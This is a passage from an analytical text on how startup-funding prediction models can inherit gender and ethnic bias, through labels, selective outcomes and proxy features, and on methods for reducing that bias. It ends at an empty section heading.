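"Male led" came first in four of the six rankings of feature importance that Cassion and colleagues describe. In the worldwide decision tree, which sorts companies by a series of simple questions, its importance was 25.6%, compared with 18.8% each for the share of founders from top universities and for having had an exit. In the worldwide random forest, which combines many such trees, its importance was 15.5%, followed by the number of founders at 13.0%. In the American decision tree, "male led" (19.34%) was almost tied with the number of exits (19.29%). In a third type of tree model, the number of founders came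 first worldwide and an all-male team came first in the United States.

These percentages represent small effects. Importance in a tree model normally means a feature's share of the model's improvement over guessing, and these models improved on it very little, so even a feature with a quarter of the importance contributed little. Their AUC was between 0.527 and 0.538 worldwide and between 0.542 and 0.576 in the United States, where guessing gives 0.5. The models were right about 63% of the time worldwide, but on unbalanced data a model can achieve that by giving the more common answer nearly every time.

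The true ranking ability may be somewhat better than the AUC figures indicate. These figures almost exactly match the recall figures, which suggests that Cassion and colleagues calculated AUC from yes-or-no answers rather than the full range of scores. That method discards the order of companies within the "yes" group and within the "no" group.

The label is a bigger problem, because every company in the comparison had raised some money. The models therefore learned to tell later rounds from earlier ones, and companies that investors had turned away altogether were missing. The models also had no feature for a company's age. *The Science of Startups* (2023) reports that women's share of the founders on Crunchbase has doubled since the mid-2000s, so women's companies in the data are probably younger on average and have had less time to reach a Series A. Some of the importance of "male led"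 may therefore be due to age.

Cassion and colleagues show that a model trained to predict funding will use gender if gender is among its inputs. They note that some earlier models of startup success included gender, and they advise leaving it out. They add that a feature such as earlier exits can also reflect women's limited access to funding, which has given them fewer chances of an exit.

### Whether a model averages out investors' errors

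A model trained on biased decisions might still treat founders better than the people who made those decisions did. Investors are inconsistent, and a partner who likes a pitch one day may turn down a similar one another day. A model gives the same features the same score every time. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) includes, among documented patterns of human judgment, the finding that a model can outperform the judge it imitates because it leaves out the judge's random errors. The economist Bo Cowgill has tested a version of this argument on hiring.

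The argument applies to bias only if investors' biases cancel out, as random errors do. Suppose ten investors each fund half of the strong companies led by men. Five of them fund 70% of the strong companies led by women, and the other five fund 30%. A model trained on all their decisions, without data on which investor made each one, learns a rate of 50% for women, the same as for men. If all ten investors instead fund 25% of those companies led by women, the model learns 25%, and more data from the same investors won't change that.

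Most real groups of investors fall somewhere in between. Arbuzov gives a formula for panels of *k* judges whose individual biases vary with variance σ² and have a correlation of ρ with each other:

variance of the panel's average bias = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If ρ is 0, averaging twelve judges reduces the variance of their bias to a twelfth. If ρ is 0.9, as it might be for people with the same training, about 91% of the variance remains, as it would with 1.1 independent judges. Averaging still reduces random error to 29% of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single judge but hardly any fairer. Any bias shared by all judges everywhere is additional, and averaging does not reduce it.

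The evidence from studies of investors is mixed. Zhang's investors showed no average penalty for women, so a model trained on all their ratings would have had little overall penalty to learn. But a penalty confined to the most attractive startups still matters, because those are the ones near the cut-off of a shortlist. On AngelList, the female investors who favoured women's companies were too few to balance the men. A model that averages investors' decisions would preserve a stereotype that most of them share, and Hebert's French results point to a shared stereotype. Lyonnet and Stern (2022) modelled French funding decisions in *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* and also found a pattern consistent with stereotypes.

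A fund might try to reduce noise by training only on cases where its partners agreed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) cautions that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that you can't tell which from the decisions alone. If the partners share a bias, it may be strongest in the cases where they agree.

Inconsistency among investors also gives founders more than one chance. Suppose ten investors decide independently, and each has a 50% chance of funding a given strong company if a man leads it and a 25% chance if a woman does. The man's chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the woman's is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. She is almost as likely as he is to get funding, although she may need more meetings and have fewer offers to choose from. If all ten instead use one model that places her just below the cut-off,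 she gets no offers. The same could happen if each investor trained a separate model, because models trained on the same Crunchbase rounds could learn the same bias.

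## Models trained to predict which companies succeed

A fund can train its model on companies' later outcomes, such as revenue after five years, survival or an exit, rather than on investors' decisions. This is the main reply to the claim that models inherit bias. If investors underrated women's companies and those companies did well anyway, the records include those results, and a model trained on them should score similar companies higher than investors did.

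The reply assumes that a company's results don't depend much on whether investors backed it, and that someone recorded the results of the companies investors turned down. Commercial venture databases meet both assumptions poorly. French government records meet them much better and provide the strongest evidence for the reply.

### Predicting revenue in France

In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (2025), a later version of their 2022 paper, Lyonnet and Stern used a government survey of 121,936 people who started companies in 1998, 2002, 2006 or 2010. They matched the survey to tax records, so they knew each company's revenue five years later, whether or not it had raised venture capital. They trained a model on the first three groups and tested it on the 37,353 companies from 2010. They left out industries in which venture capitalists had hardly ever invested.

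The model used over a hundred facts that an investor could learn at a first look, including the founder's gender, age, education and earlier jobs, and the company's industry, location and number of employees. It predicted revenue at age five, counted as zero for companies that had closed. Venture capitalists had backed 120 of the test companies, about 0.3%, so Lyonnet and Stern compared those with the 120 that had the highest predicted revenue.

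The model's picks earned €1.34 million on average in their fifth year, and the funded companies €283,000. Of the model's picks, 91% were still operating, compared with 69% of the funded companies. The founders differed too:

| Founders | All test companies | Funded by venture capitalists | Highest predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
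| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant for elite schools and Paris, but not for women. With 120 companies in each group, 9% and 14% are about 11 and 17 women, a gap that chance could easily produce. In slides for a March 2025 workshop, Lyonnet and Stern report that versions of the model trained on other outcomes also selected more women than investors did. They add that this does not necessarily mean investors are biased.

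Women's share of the model's picks was also only half their share of all founders. Venture capitalists can't have caused much of this gap, because they funded so few companies that even a complete refusal to back women would barely have changed women's average revenue. Women may have started companies in lower-revenue industries, started smaller ones, or had more trouble with banks and customers. If banks or customers treated women unfairly, the model has inherited a bias that didn't come from venture capital.

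A more basic objection is that venture capitalists might never have wanted the model's picks. Jang and Kaplan point out that the French data don't identify the companies that investors considered. The model's picks and the funded companies do look like different kinds of business. Only 1% of the picks were in high-tech industries, compared with 13% of the funded companies. The picks began with nearly seven employees on average, and the funded companies with 2.3. A new idea motivated 39% of the funded companies' founders but only 5% of the picks' founders. A solid firm with high revenue may be a poor venture investment if nobody will ever buy it for many times what investors paid. The venture capitalists did better on exits, with ten among their 120 companies compared with four among the model's picks.

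Lyonnet and Stern dealt with this by narrowing the pool. In one version the model could choose only companies whose founders had named finance as a major difficulty. In others, each replacement had to match a funded company on industry and location, or on plans for growth, hiring and innovation. The gap in revenue shrank but did not close. They also estimated that, if investors had got typical terms on their own deals, the terms on the model's picks would have to be worse than those on about 92% of French early-stage deals to erase its advantage.

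### How Lyonnet and Stern measured overweighting

Lyonnet and Stern also trained a separate model to predict which companies venture capitalists funded. Its AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. With only the founder's age, gender and education, the AUC was still 0.60. When they restricted the revenue model to the same three facts, the companies it picked did much worse. These facts therefore seem to predict investors' decisions better than they predict how a company will perform.

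This doesn't yet show that investors gave gender too much weight, because gender does help to predict success in these data. Men's companies had more exits. The question is whether investors reacted to gender more strongly than that difference justified. To find out, Lyonnet and Stern made two forecasts of each company's chance of an exit, one from all the features and one from gender alone, and fitted this equation to the funding decisions:

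chance of funding = β₀ + β₁ × (forecast from all features) + β₂ × (forecast from gender alone)

The full forecast already accounts for all the information gender provides about exits, including its interactions with other features. If investors cared only about exits and judged them well, the forecast from gender alone would not further affect their decisions, and β₂ would be zero. A positive β₂ means that they favoured men by more than the difference in prospects warranted, while a negative one would mean that they gave gender too little weight.

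Lyonnet and Stern found that, at the same predicted chance of an exit, men were 0.14 percentage points more likely than women to get venture capital, a statistically significant gap. Only 0.32% of companies got any, so the gap amounts to 43% of the average rate. It was 0.68 points for graduates of elite schools, who were about three times as likely to get funding as their prospects justified, and 0.31 points for companies in Paris, which were almost twice as likely. Investors also gave too much weight to having founded a company before. Lyonnet and Stern found no such gap for age, nationality or coming from a family of entrepreneurs.

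They think investors exaggerate real differences. Men led 81% of the companies in the top 1% by revenue and 70% of the rest, and elite-school graduates were more than twice as common in the top group. An investor who looks for huge successes will remember founders like these and may overestimate how well resembling them predicts success. A model trained on funding decisions would learn this exaggerated difference, while one trained on revenue would learn something closer to the real one, which is a good argument for using outcomes as labels.

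The estimate for gender would be roughly the same, though, if investors ignored gender but men sought venture capital about 1.4 times as often as women with the same prospects. Lyonnet and Stern respond that founders who don't seek venture capital are probably reacting sensibly to how investors behave. That may be right, but the estimate then includes both women's decisions not to apply and investors' decisions to reject them. A model trained on funding labels would learn the gap whichever decisions caused it.

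### How money carries bias into results

Venture capital pays for staff, equipment and time to fix mistakes, and investors introduce companies to customers and buyers. Lyonnet and Stern cite earlier studies that found venture capital has a large positive effect on companies' performance. If so, a company that investors unfairly refused will tend to do worse than it would have with their money, and its poor result will look like evidence that they were right to refuse it.

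Take a group of equally strong companies that succeed 40% of the time with funding and 20% without it. Investors fund 50% of the men's companies and 25% of the women's, as in the example of 2,000 founders. The success rates are then:

men: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 20% = 30%

women: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

A model that receives gender and predicts success will score the women's companies five points lower. It has made no error, since women's companies in the records really did succeed less often, but the whole difference comes from the investors. In general:

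gap in success = (effect of funding on success) × (gap in funding)

Here that is 20 points × 25 points, or 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Labelling companies by outcome has weakened the bias, since men were twice as likely as women to get funding but only 1.2 times as likely to succeed. How much of the bias survives depends on how strongly funding affects the chosen outcome. The gap would vanish if funding made no difference to success, but if companies without funding never succeeded, the success rates would be 20% for men and 10% for women, the same two-to-one ratio as for funding. Even if the scores are less biased, the shortlist may not be, because a fund with few places would still take the men's companies first.

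Exits are close to the bad end of this range. In the French test data, 10 of the 120 funded companies had an exit, or 8.3%, compared with 108 of the other 37,233, or 0.3%. Some of that difference must come from investors choosing well, but investors also work to arrange sales and listings, because that is how they get paid. Lyonnet and Stern chose revenue as their main label partly for this reason, and warn that a model trained on exits would favour companies that match venture capitalists' past preferences. (Their test for overweighting does use exits. If investors' help raised men's exit rates, the test would tend to understate the bias, but few of the exits involved venture capital.)

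A developer could try to remove the effect of funding by including in the training data whether each past company was funded, then scoring every new company as if it had been. In the example, this would work perfectly, because funded companies succeeded 40% of the time whether women or men led them. It works less well if investors held the women they funded to a different standard from the men.

Some companies adjust the scores directly. Built In's *Meet Fundr, the Startup That Wants to Use AI* describes a service that scores young companies for angel investors. Its founder argues that most people who have succeeded in tech were wealthy white men, and that a model has to offset this. Fundr therefore asks founders about their race and income and gives extra weight to those from under-represented backgrounds. It is hard to decide how much weight to give. The right correction in the example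 above is five points, but calculating it requires knowing the effect of funding and the size of the investors' bias, which real records don't include.

### An algorithm against 255 business angels

Blohm, Antretter and colleagues (2020), in *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!*, compared an algorithm with 255 business angels who had each made at least three investments through a large European platform. The platform had invited 623 companies to pitch, and the angels had invested in 51 of them. Financial returns existed only for those 51, too few to train a model, so they trained the algorithm to predict survival, which they could check for every company by seeing whether its website was still running. They trained it on the 572 companies the angels had not funded and tested it on the 51 the angels had funded.

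The model's inputs came from the platform, trade registers, founders' LinkedIn profiles, Google search trends and 422,444 tweets. Given a pair of companies, the model ranked their survival correctly about 60% of the time, which is modest. Blohm and colleagues then built imaginary portfolios of the companies with the lowest predicted risk of closing. These earned 7.26% a year on average, while the angels earned 2.56%. The returns are based largely on the platform's own valuations, not completed sales. Angels with above-average experience who also scored low on three measured biases outperformed the model's portfolios, earning 22.75%.

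The three biases were a preference for companies in the angel's own country, overconfidence (measured by unusually large stakes) and loss aversion (measured by a preference for more mature companies). None concerned gender or ethnicity. Blohm and colleagues call the algorithm a "mostly unbiased" benchmark, which is reasonable for these three biases, since a program that ranks companies by their risk of closing has no home country and doesn't decide how much to invest. That doesn't show that the algorithm treats women and men equally. The main comparison also couldn't show much about founders whom angels had unfairly refused, because all 51 companies in it had already received the angels' money.

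One of the model's inputs shows how an old disadvantage could get in. The equity capital that a company had before the angels invested was the second most important predictor of survival, behind only the negative emotion in its tweets. If women started with less capital because earlier backers had refused them, the model would mark their companies down for it. The prediction might be quite accurate, since companies with little money do run out of it. (Some founders have less capital because their families are poorer, in which case the model passes on inequality of wealth and not investors' bias.)

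Malin Malmström, a professor of entrepreneurship who worked on the comparison, made the same argument when the team published its results in *Harvard Business Review*. In Luleå University of Technology's *AI or human* (2020), she says that if women got less funding in the past and their companies developed less well as a result, the algorithm will perpetuate this. She accepts that survival and returns are fairly objective measures, and that the algorithm generally chose better than the angel investors did. But she objects that these measures also reflect how people treated a company.

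The *Harvard Business Review* article asked in its title whether algorithms make better and fairer investments than angel investors. In *Algorithms and venture investment decisions*, a rejoinder to both articles, Levy and Liguori (2021) challenged the articles' assumptions about algorithmic bias. They argue that people and algorithms are both biased, often for systemic reasons and even when everyone means well, and that human intuition remains hard to imitate. Their criticism is reasonable on the question of fairness. The comparison of returns is evidence that the algorithm picked more profitable companies, but not that it picked them more fairly, because a portfolio can earn more while leaving out more women.

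### Companies whose results nobody can know

Nobody knows how a company that investors refused would have done with their money. This is the problem of selective labels, in which some outcomes exist only for the cases an earlier decision-maker selected. Returns are the clearest example. Jang and Kaplan's Chicago fund can learn its return on only about 1.3% of the deals it considered, because it invested only in those.

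Measuring success by revenue or survival reduces the problem, because refused companies also have those outcomes. But they show how a refused company did without venture capital, and an investor wants to know how it would do with the money. The Asian lender that Hu and colleagues studied approved every applicant for a month to find out how they would do with a loan, which it could afford because its loans were small. A venture fund that did the same would have to put large sums into companies it expected to fail.

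Many funds would naturally train a model on the companies they backed, since they know those best. Bias can then have the opposite effect from the one in the previous example. Suppose a third of men's companies have a 10% chance of success, a third have a 20% chance and a third have a 30% chance, and the same is true of women's companies. The companies look identical in the data, but an investor can tell them apart after a meeting. The investor funds a man's company if its chance is at least 10%, but a woman's only if its chance is at least 20%.

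Among the funded companies, 20% of the men's and 25% of the women's succeed. A model trained only on these companies, with gender among its features, will score every new woman at 25% and every new man at 20%. It favours women, although the two groups of applicants are equally good. This is why Rambachan and Roth found that the effect of police bias on a model depends on whether the model predicts what a search found or whom officers searched.

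The reversal happens only if investors used information that the model lacks. If the data included each company's true chance of success, the model would compare companies with the same chance and find no difference between men and women. Startup databases leave out the meeting between founders and investors, so some reversal is plausible. A reversal would also fit the findings of Hebert and of Ewens and Townsend that women's companies did better than men's after investors backed them.

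Other kinds of unfair treatment have the opposite effect. Women who get funded may receive less money than men, or less help from their investors, and their companies may then do worse. A model trained on funded companies would count those results as evidence that women's companies are weaker. To tell whether a model will penalise women or favour them, one therefore has to know which companies are in the training data and what investors did after choosing them, as well as what the label is.

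### Judging only the investments that were made

Davenport (2022), in *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, judged only companies that investors had funded, to avoid guessing about the ones they had refused. He started with 16,054 American startups that had gone through leading accelerators and incubators, programmes that support very young companies, between 2009 and 2016. He trained a model on those that finished before 2014 to predict whether a company would go public, find a buyer or reach a late financing round, then tested it on later ones.

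Davenport estimates that about half of the venture capitalists' investments were predictably bad, meaning that they would have done better to put the money into shares or bonds. Putting the money from the worse half into the stock market instead would have raised returns by 7 to 41 percentage points, and he estimates that the mistakes cost more than $900 million in total. These venture capitalists still beat the stock market because of the better half of their investments. The method can identify companies that investors should have refused, but not good companies that they missed, so it can't show how many women they wrongly turned down.

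Davenport also found that investors gave too much weight to founders' characteristics, especially when the company was weak. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) cites founders' schools and the number of board seats they held as examples. Davenport concludes that investors should have paid more attention to information about the business than to information about the people.

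Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's data, which came from PitchBook, may have look-ahead bias. He meant to use only what investors could have known when a company was in its accelerator, but that is hard to guarantee with a database that overwrites old entries. Text was the most influential input to his model. If PitchBook updated successful companies' descriptions as they grew, the model would have used information that investors didn't have. Its results would then overstate both how careless investors were and how useful information about the business was at the time.

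The objection weakens Davenport's figures more than his conclusion that investors rely too heavily on who the founders are. Jang and Kaplan's own evidence also supports this conclusion, and later updates can't have affected their data because the Chicago fund scored companies before it decided whether to invest. Lyonnet and Stern reached a similar result with survey answers from each company's first year or so. The conclusion therefore has support from three studies with different data and different flaws.

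Davenport's label can also carry over investors' bias, because it counts a late financing round as a success and so partly measures whether investors chose to fund the company.

### Results at funds that rely on data

For a fund, avoiding failures matters less than finding the few companies that make most of the money. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that French investors would have raised their average return by about 40% if they had dropped the half of their companies with the lowest predicted revenue. Investing only in the top 1% of all companies would have raised it by nearly 200%. (They had to infer these returns from revenue and typical deal terms.)

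Lyonnet and Stern cite a 2023 study by Maxime Bonelli, which found that data-driven venture capitalists were better at avoiding startups that fail but less likely to pick huge successes. Using data may therefore help funds more with the less valuable task. The result is about returns, not gender or ethnicity, but it could still matter for founders who don't resemble earlier winners. A model has many failures to learn from but few huge successes, and if past investors seldom backed a certain kind of founder, the records may contain no huge success by anyone like them.

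## How gender and ethnicity return through correlated features

A fund can leave gender and ethnicity out of its model, whichever label it trains on. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. Kim (2022) reports in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that specialists agree it fails to prevent biased results, even though they disagree about how to define fairness. Any reasonably rich set of records contains proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected trait and can stand in for it in a decision.

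### What makes a feature a proxy

Many facts about a person correlate slightly with gender or ethnicity, so correlation alone is too broad a test for a proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) set two conditions. Some step in the model's calculation must produce a result strongly associated with the protected trait, and changing that result must be able to change the model's output.

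One example is a bank that decides on home loans by zip code in a place with two mostly White zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank accepts applicants from the mostly White areas and refuses those from the mostly Black ones, its rule correlates with race and determines who gets a loan, so the bank is using a proxy for race. If it instead accepts one mostly White area and one mostly Black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, it still decides by zip code, but its rule no longer correlates with race.

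Another bank approves only keen applicants from White areas and only half-hearted applicants, who are less likely to take the loan, from Black areas. If half the applicants in each area are keen, both groups have the same approval rate, so comparing the rates won't reveal the problem. Datta and colleagues therefore examine the steps inside the program as well as its results. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends the method to models that predict a number. A fund that buys scores from a vendor can't examine these steps unless the vendor shares the model.

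Few real proxies match a trait perfectly, so Datta and colleagues measure the association on a scale from 0 to 1:

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

Here X is the result of the step, Z is the trait, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X when Z is known. To measure influence, the analyst replaces one person's result with that of another person chosen at random and counts how often the model's output changes. The analyst also chooses a threshold for each measure.

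A feature that passes both thresholds is not necessarily discriminatory. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to people, because it depends on law and ethics. They note that American law does not treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy, even when it correlates highly with race, and that business necessity can excuse the use of some proxies.

### How a credential restores the old pattern

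In the example of 2,000 founders, 200 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women lead strong companies. Past investors funded 50% of the men's strong companies but 25% of the women's. A model given each company's strength but not the founder's gender filled its 200 places with about 100 men and 100 women.

Now suppose the model also receives a credential, such as membership of a founders' club, that 60% of men and 20% of women hold. The credential is unrelated to a company's strength, and the investors ignored it. The strong companies then divide as follows.

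| Strong companies | Led by men | Led by women | Funded in the past | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 120 | 40 | 60 + 10 = 70 of 160 | 0.438 |
| Without the credential | 80 | 160 | 40 + 40 = 80 of 240 | 0.333 |

The model first takes all 160 strong companies with the credential. The remaining 40 places go at random to the 240 strong companies without it, a third of which have male founders:

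men: 120 + 40 × 80/240 = about 133

women: 40 + 40 × 160/240 = about 67

Women led a third of the companies that investors funded in the past, and they lead a third of those the model picks, even though the model never received anyone's gender. Companies with the credential have a better funding record only because men, whom the investors favoured, lead more of them.

The credential is an imperfect proxy for gender. All 40 strong women who hold it get a place, while the 80 strong men without it share about 13 places. If the fund had only 160 places, women would get a quarter of them, a smaller share than the old investors gave them.

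Routine checks could easily miss the problem. On Datta and colleagues' scale, the association between this credential and gender is only 0.07. Adding the credential also raises the model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.72, so a developer who keeps every feature that improves the test result would keep this one.

### Which startup features could act as proxies

The risk is greatest for young companies, where, as Cassion and colleagues point out, a model has to rely mainly on the founders' characteristics.

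A founder's name is the most obvious proxy. Cook and colleagues used names and photographs to identify founders' race, and a model given names could learn the same associations. Deleting a column of names does not remove them from the title pages and email addresses in pitch decks that a language model reads. The model may also use other clues in the text, such as membership of a women's business network, much as Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Writing style might also reveal gender or a first language, though probably less reliably, since co-founders, pitch coaches and writing software alter it.

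Mutual contacts are a plausible proxy because many deals come through networks. *Matching Startup Founders to Investors* (2018) cites an earlier study that found women were outside the formal, mostly male venture capital network. A feature that counts the contacts a founder shares with a fund's partners would then favour men. Information about a company's existing investors may have a similar effect. Of the 57 prediction studies that Jafari and colleagues reviewed, 26 used this information.

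A founder's university can act as a proxy for gender even if it reveals the gender of only a few founders. Suppose 1% of female founders and no men attended a women's college. An average measure of association would be close to zero, because the feature reveals nothing about the other 99% of women, but a flexible model could still identify the women who attended. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) therefore looks for the single value, or range of values, that most strongly indicates membership of a group.

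Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, measures this by dividing the value's frequency inside the group by its frequency outside it. For the credential in the example, the ratio for men is 60% / 20%, or 3. If there are equal numbers of male and female founders, a value needs a ratio of at least 19 to identify a founder's gender with 95% certainty, so a rule with that threshold would not flag the credential. The user chooses the threshold, and regulators have given little guidance on where to set it.

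Location is the standard example of a proxy for race in the United States, because residential segregation makes a zip code informative about its residents' race. The city where a startup has its office is usually a much weaker clue, but it can still matter if investors favour a city where few founders from a particular group live.

Jafari and colleagues found that 34 of the 57 studies used sector or market labels. Sector is related to gender, but sector alone can't reproduce the penalty Hebert found for women in male-dominated sectors, because a model given only the sector scores men and women in the same sector equally. The model would need another feature, such as a name, to tell them apart. Sector can still carry over a different bias, in which investors undervalue whole sectors because women tend to work in them.

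Several features that each weakly predict a protected trait can also predict it strongly together. Ceccon and colleagues measure this by training a second model to predict the trait from all the other features, and they use its AUC to measure how strong the proxies are. A fund could run the same test if it knew the gender or ethnicity of at least a sample of the founders in its data.

### Proxies that also predict success

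The fund in the example loses nothing important by dropping the credential, because all 200 companies on the shortlist are still strong. The model's AUC falls slightly, but only because the model has become worse at copying biased decisions.

Other proxies do predict success. Suppose founders do better when they have long experience in the industry they sell to, more men have such experience, and past investors ignored it. A model that uses experience will choose more men, but the investors didn't cause that gap. Employers may have caused it by treating women unfairly. A fund might want to correct for that, but if it deletes the feature, it will miss some good companies. Both the credential and industry experience can meet Datta and colleagues' two conditions, so their method requires a person to decide which uses are acceptable.

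A founder's earlier exits reflect both ability and past favour from investors. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have each started one company before, and half of each group are able founders. Investors funded 500 of the men and 250 of the women without regard to ability. With funding, 40% of able founders and 8% of the others reached an exit, and nobody did without it. That leaves 120 men and 60 women with an exit. Five in six of these founders are able, among both the men and the women, so an exit is good evidence of ability. But a fund that ranks founders with an exit first will have two men for every woman at the top of its list, although the original groups were equally able.

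Recording whether each founder's earlier company had funding would help a little, because the model could then distinguish a founder who failed with investors' money from one who never received any. But the model would still rank founders with an exit first, and two thirds of them would still be men.

Under a test proposed by Prince and Schwarcz and described in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025), a feature is a proxy only if it stops predicting the outcome once the analyst controls for the protected trait. The credential is a proxy by this test, and industry experience is not. But the test also fails to count earlier exits as a proxy, because they predict ability among men and among women separately. Hellman makes the same criticism using zip codes, which would still help predict loan repayment after controlling for race because they also reflect wealth and income.

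### Johnson's argument that proxies can't simply be removed

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that removing proxies creates a dilemma. A model is trained to find the best available predictors, so if a developer deletes a protected trait that helps predict the label, the model will use features that correlate with it. If the developer deletes those too, the model will use others. Because past discrimination has shaped so much of society, many of the best predictors are also proxies, and removing more of them is likely to make the model less accurate.

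Johnson gives the example of a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and judges the applicants by their publications. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16% of published papers, so counting publications puts them at a disadvantage. If the committee ignores publications, it loses a reasonable guide to who will succeed by the usual academic standards, and any other criterion may raise the same problem. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic way to choose between accuracy and avoiding proxies.

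One objection is that accuracy is measured against a label that may itself be biased. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that, for this reason, there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The credential supports this argument, since removing it lowers accuracy only when accuracy is measured against biased funding decisions. Johnson partly anticipates the point when she says that oppressive social structures have also shaped the standards by which we judge accuracy. The objection is weaker for a feature like industry experience, because a fund that ignored it would miss companies that would have succeeded.

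Even when removing information about race or gender makes a model less accurate, the loss can be small. In a study of online lending, *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), researchers made the model's features independent of race, which reduced its accuracy by about 0.5%. They explain that race was only weakly correlated with both the other features and repayment, and that the loss would be larger if both correlations were strong. The loss may be larger for startup data when the model is trained to predict funding, because investors' bias itself creates a correlation between gender and funding.

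Hellman raises the more basic difficulty that people disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. On some accounts, a feature is a proxy if it is statistically linked to the trait. Under US constitutional law, someone must have intended to use the feature to select people by the trait. On that view, almost no trained model uses proxies, because nobody chose its features in order to exclude anyone. In later work, Johnson counts a feature as a proxy if a history of discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Earlier exits would then be a proxy for gender if women had fewer exits because investors refused to fund them.

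Hellman's counterexample to the historical view is an insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Group membership looks like a proxy even if nobody ever discriminated against people with the disease. She argues that calling a feature a proxy means that we should treat using it like using the trait itself. That judgment requires a view about why discrimination is wrong, which no statistical test can supply, and this makes Johnson's conclusion more persuasive. A developer who has decided that a feature is a problem can do more than keep or delete it.

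### Repairs and their costs

Deletion works well for a feature like the credential, which predicts only whom investors favoured in the past. Deleting every correlated feature would also discard useful information. Kim warns that race influences so many aspects of American life that removing everything correlated with it may leave no meaningful model.

Another option is to reweight the training data. A common method chooses weights that make funding equally common among men and women. In the example, each funded woman counts as 1.5 companies and each funded man as 0.75, with small adjustments for the companies that investors refused. The score of strong companies with the credential falls from 0.438 to 0.395, and the score of those without it rises from 0.333 to 0.365. The gap shrinks by about 70%, but the shortlist doesn't change, because companies with the credential still rank first. The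 method equalises overall funding rates but leaves some of the bias against strong women.

A developer can also penalise differences between the groups' scores during training, or set a separate cut-off for each group. With cut-offs that give 100 places to each gender, the fund in the example would back 100 strong companies founded by men and 100 founded by women. But it would have to know each new founder's gender and decide which difference between the groups to remove. Equal numbers of places are reasonable here because both groups have the same number of strong companies; otherwise, the fund would have to pass over stronger companies for weaker ones. A fund could instead require the model to recognise the same share of strong companies in each group, but it can't tell from real records which companies are strong.

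It is also possible to use gender in training but not when scoring new companies. Suppose the developer trains the model on strength, the credential and gender together. The model learns a score of 0.5 for strong companies led by men and 0.25 for those led by women, with or without the credential, because the credential adds nothing once gender is known. The developer then scores every new company twice, once as if a man led it and once as if a woman did, and takes the average:

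(0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

Every strong company gets this score, so the shortlist returns to about 100 men and 100 women. Without gender in the training data, the model couldn't have learned that the credential was only a proxy for gender. The method does not correct for earlier exits, which predict success even among founders of the same gender.

Sharma proposes changing the proxy. For instance, a lender that uses length of credit history could cap it at some number of years, so that very high values no longer identify older people. More generally, a program is trained to correct each person's value using the non-proxy features, so that no range of the adjusted feature is too concentrated in one group. The program needs the protected trait during training but not afterwards. In Sharma's tests, the adjusted features kept some of the predictive value that deletion would have lost. The method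 adjusts one feature at a time, so several harmless-looking features could still reveal the trait together.

### A test on 21,000 startups

In *Mitigating Discriminatory Biases in Success Prediction Models for Venture Capitals*, Te, Wieland and colleagues (2023) tested a way to reduce bias in models trained on Crunchbase data. The models were trained to distinguish 8,537 startups that had reached a Series A round from 12,457 that the researchers classed as failures, using more than 400 features from before that round. The researchers considered six sensitive attributes: country, gender, education, university, race and ethnicity.

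The repair, called gradient reversal, uses a neural network that splits into branches after several shared layers. One branch predicts success, and another predicts a trait such as gender. Training adjusts the shared layers to improve the success predictions and worsen the trait predictions, so the shared layers' output becomes less useful for predicting gender. The trait branch is needed only during training.

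The gaps in the table are differences between groups, in percentage points, in how often a model recognised companies that did reach Series A.

| Model | AUC | Gender gap | Race gap | University gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.849 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Sensitive attributes deleted | 0.839 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Repaired for gender only | 0.859 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Repaired for all six attributes | 0.827 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

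Deleting the attributes barely reduced the gender gap and slightly increased the race gap. The repair for gender cut the gender gap by three quarters, but the university gap rose to 12.9 points. Repairing all six attributes together reduced all three gaps in the table and lowered the AUC by only 0.022. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since Te and colleagues give no margins of error and some repaired models scored better than the original.

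To check how much information about a deleted attribute remained in the network, the researchers froze its shared layers and trained a new final layer to predict whether each startup began in the United States. The AUC was 0.797 when the original model had been trained with the sensitive attributes and 0.778 when it had not, so deleting them removed very little of this information. The currency of a startup's earlier funding was one remaining clue to its origin. Gradient reversal lowered the AUC to 0.607, still above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

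This is good evidence that startup data contain strong proxies, at least for country. It is weaker evidence that the repaired model treats women fairly, because reaching Series A depends on investors' decisions. If investors wrongly refused a woman's company, it may count as a failure in the data, and the model can reject it without widening the measured gap. The race results also rely on a program that guessed race from founders' names.

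### Giving extra weight to underrepresented founders

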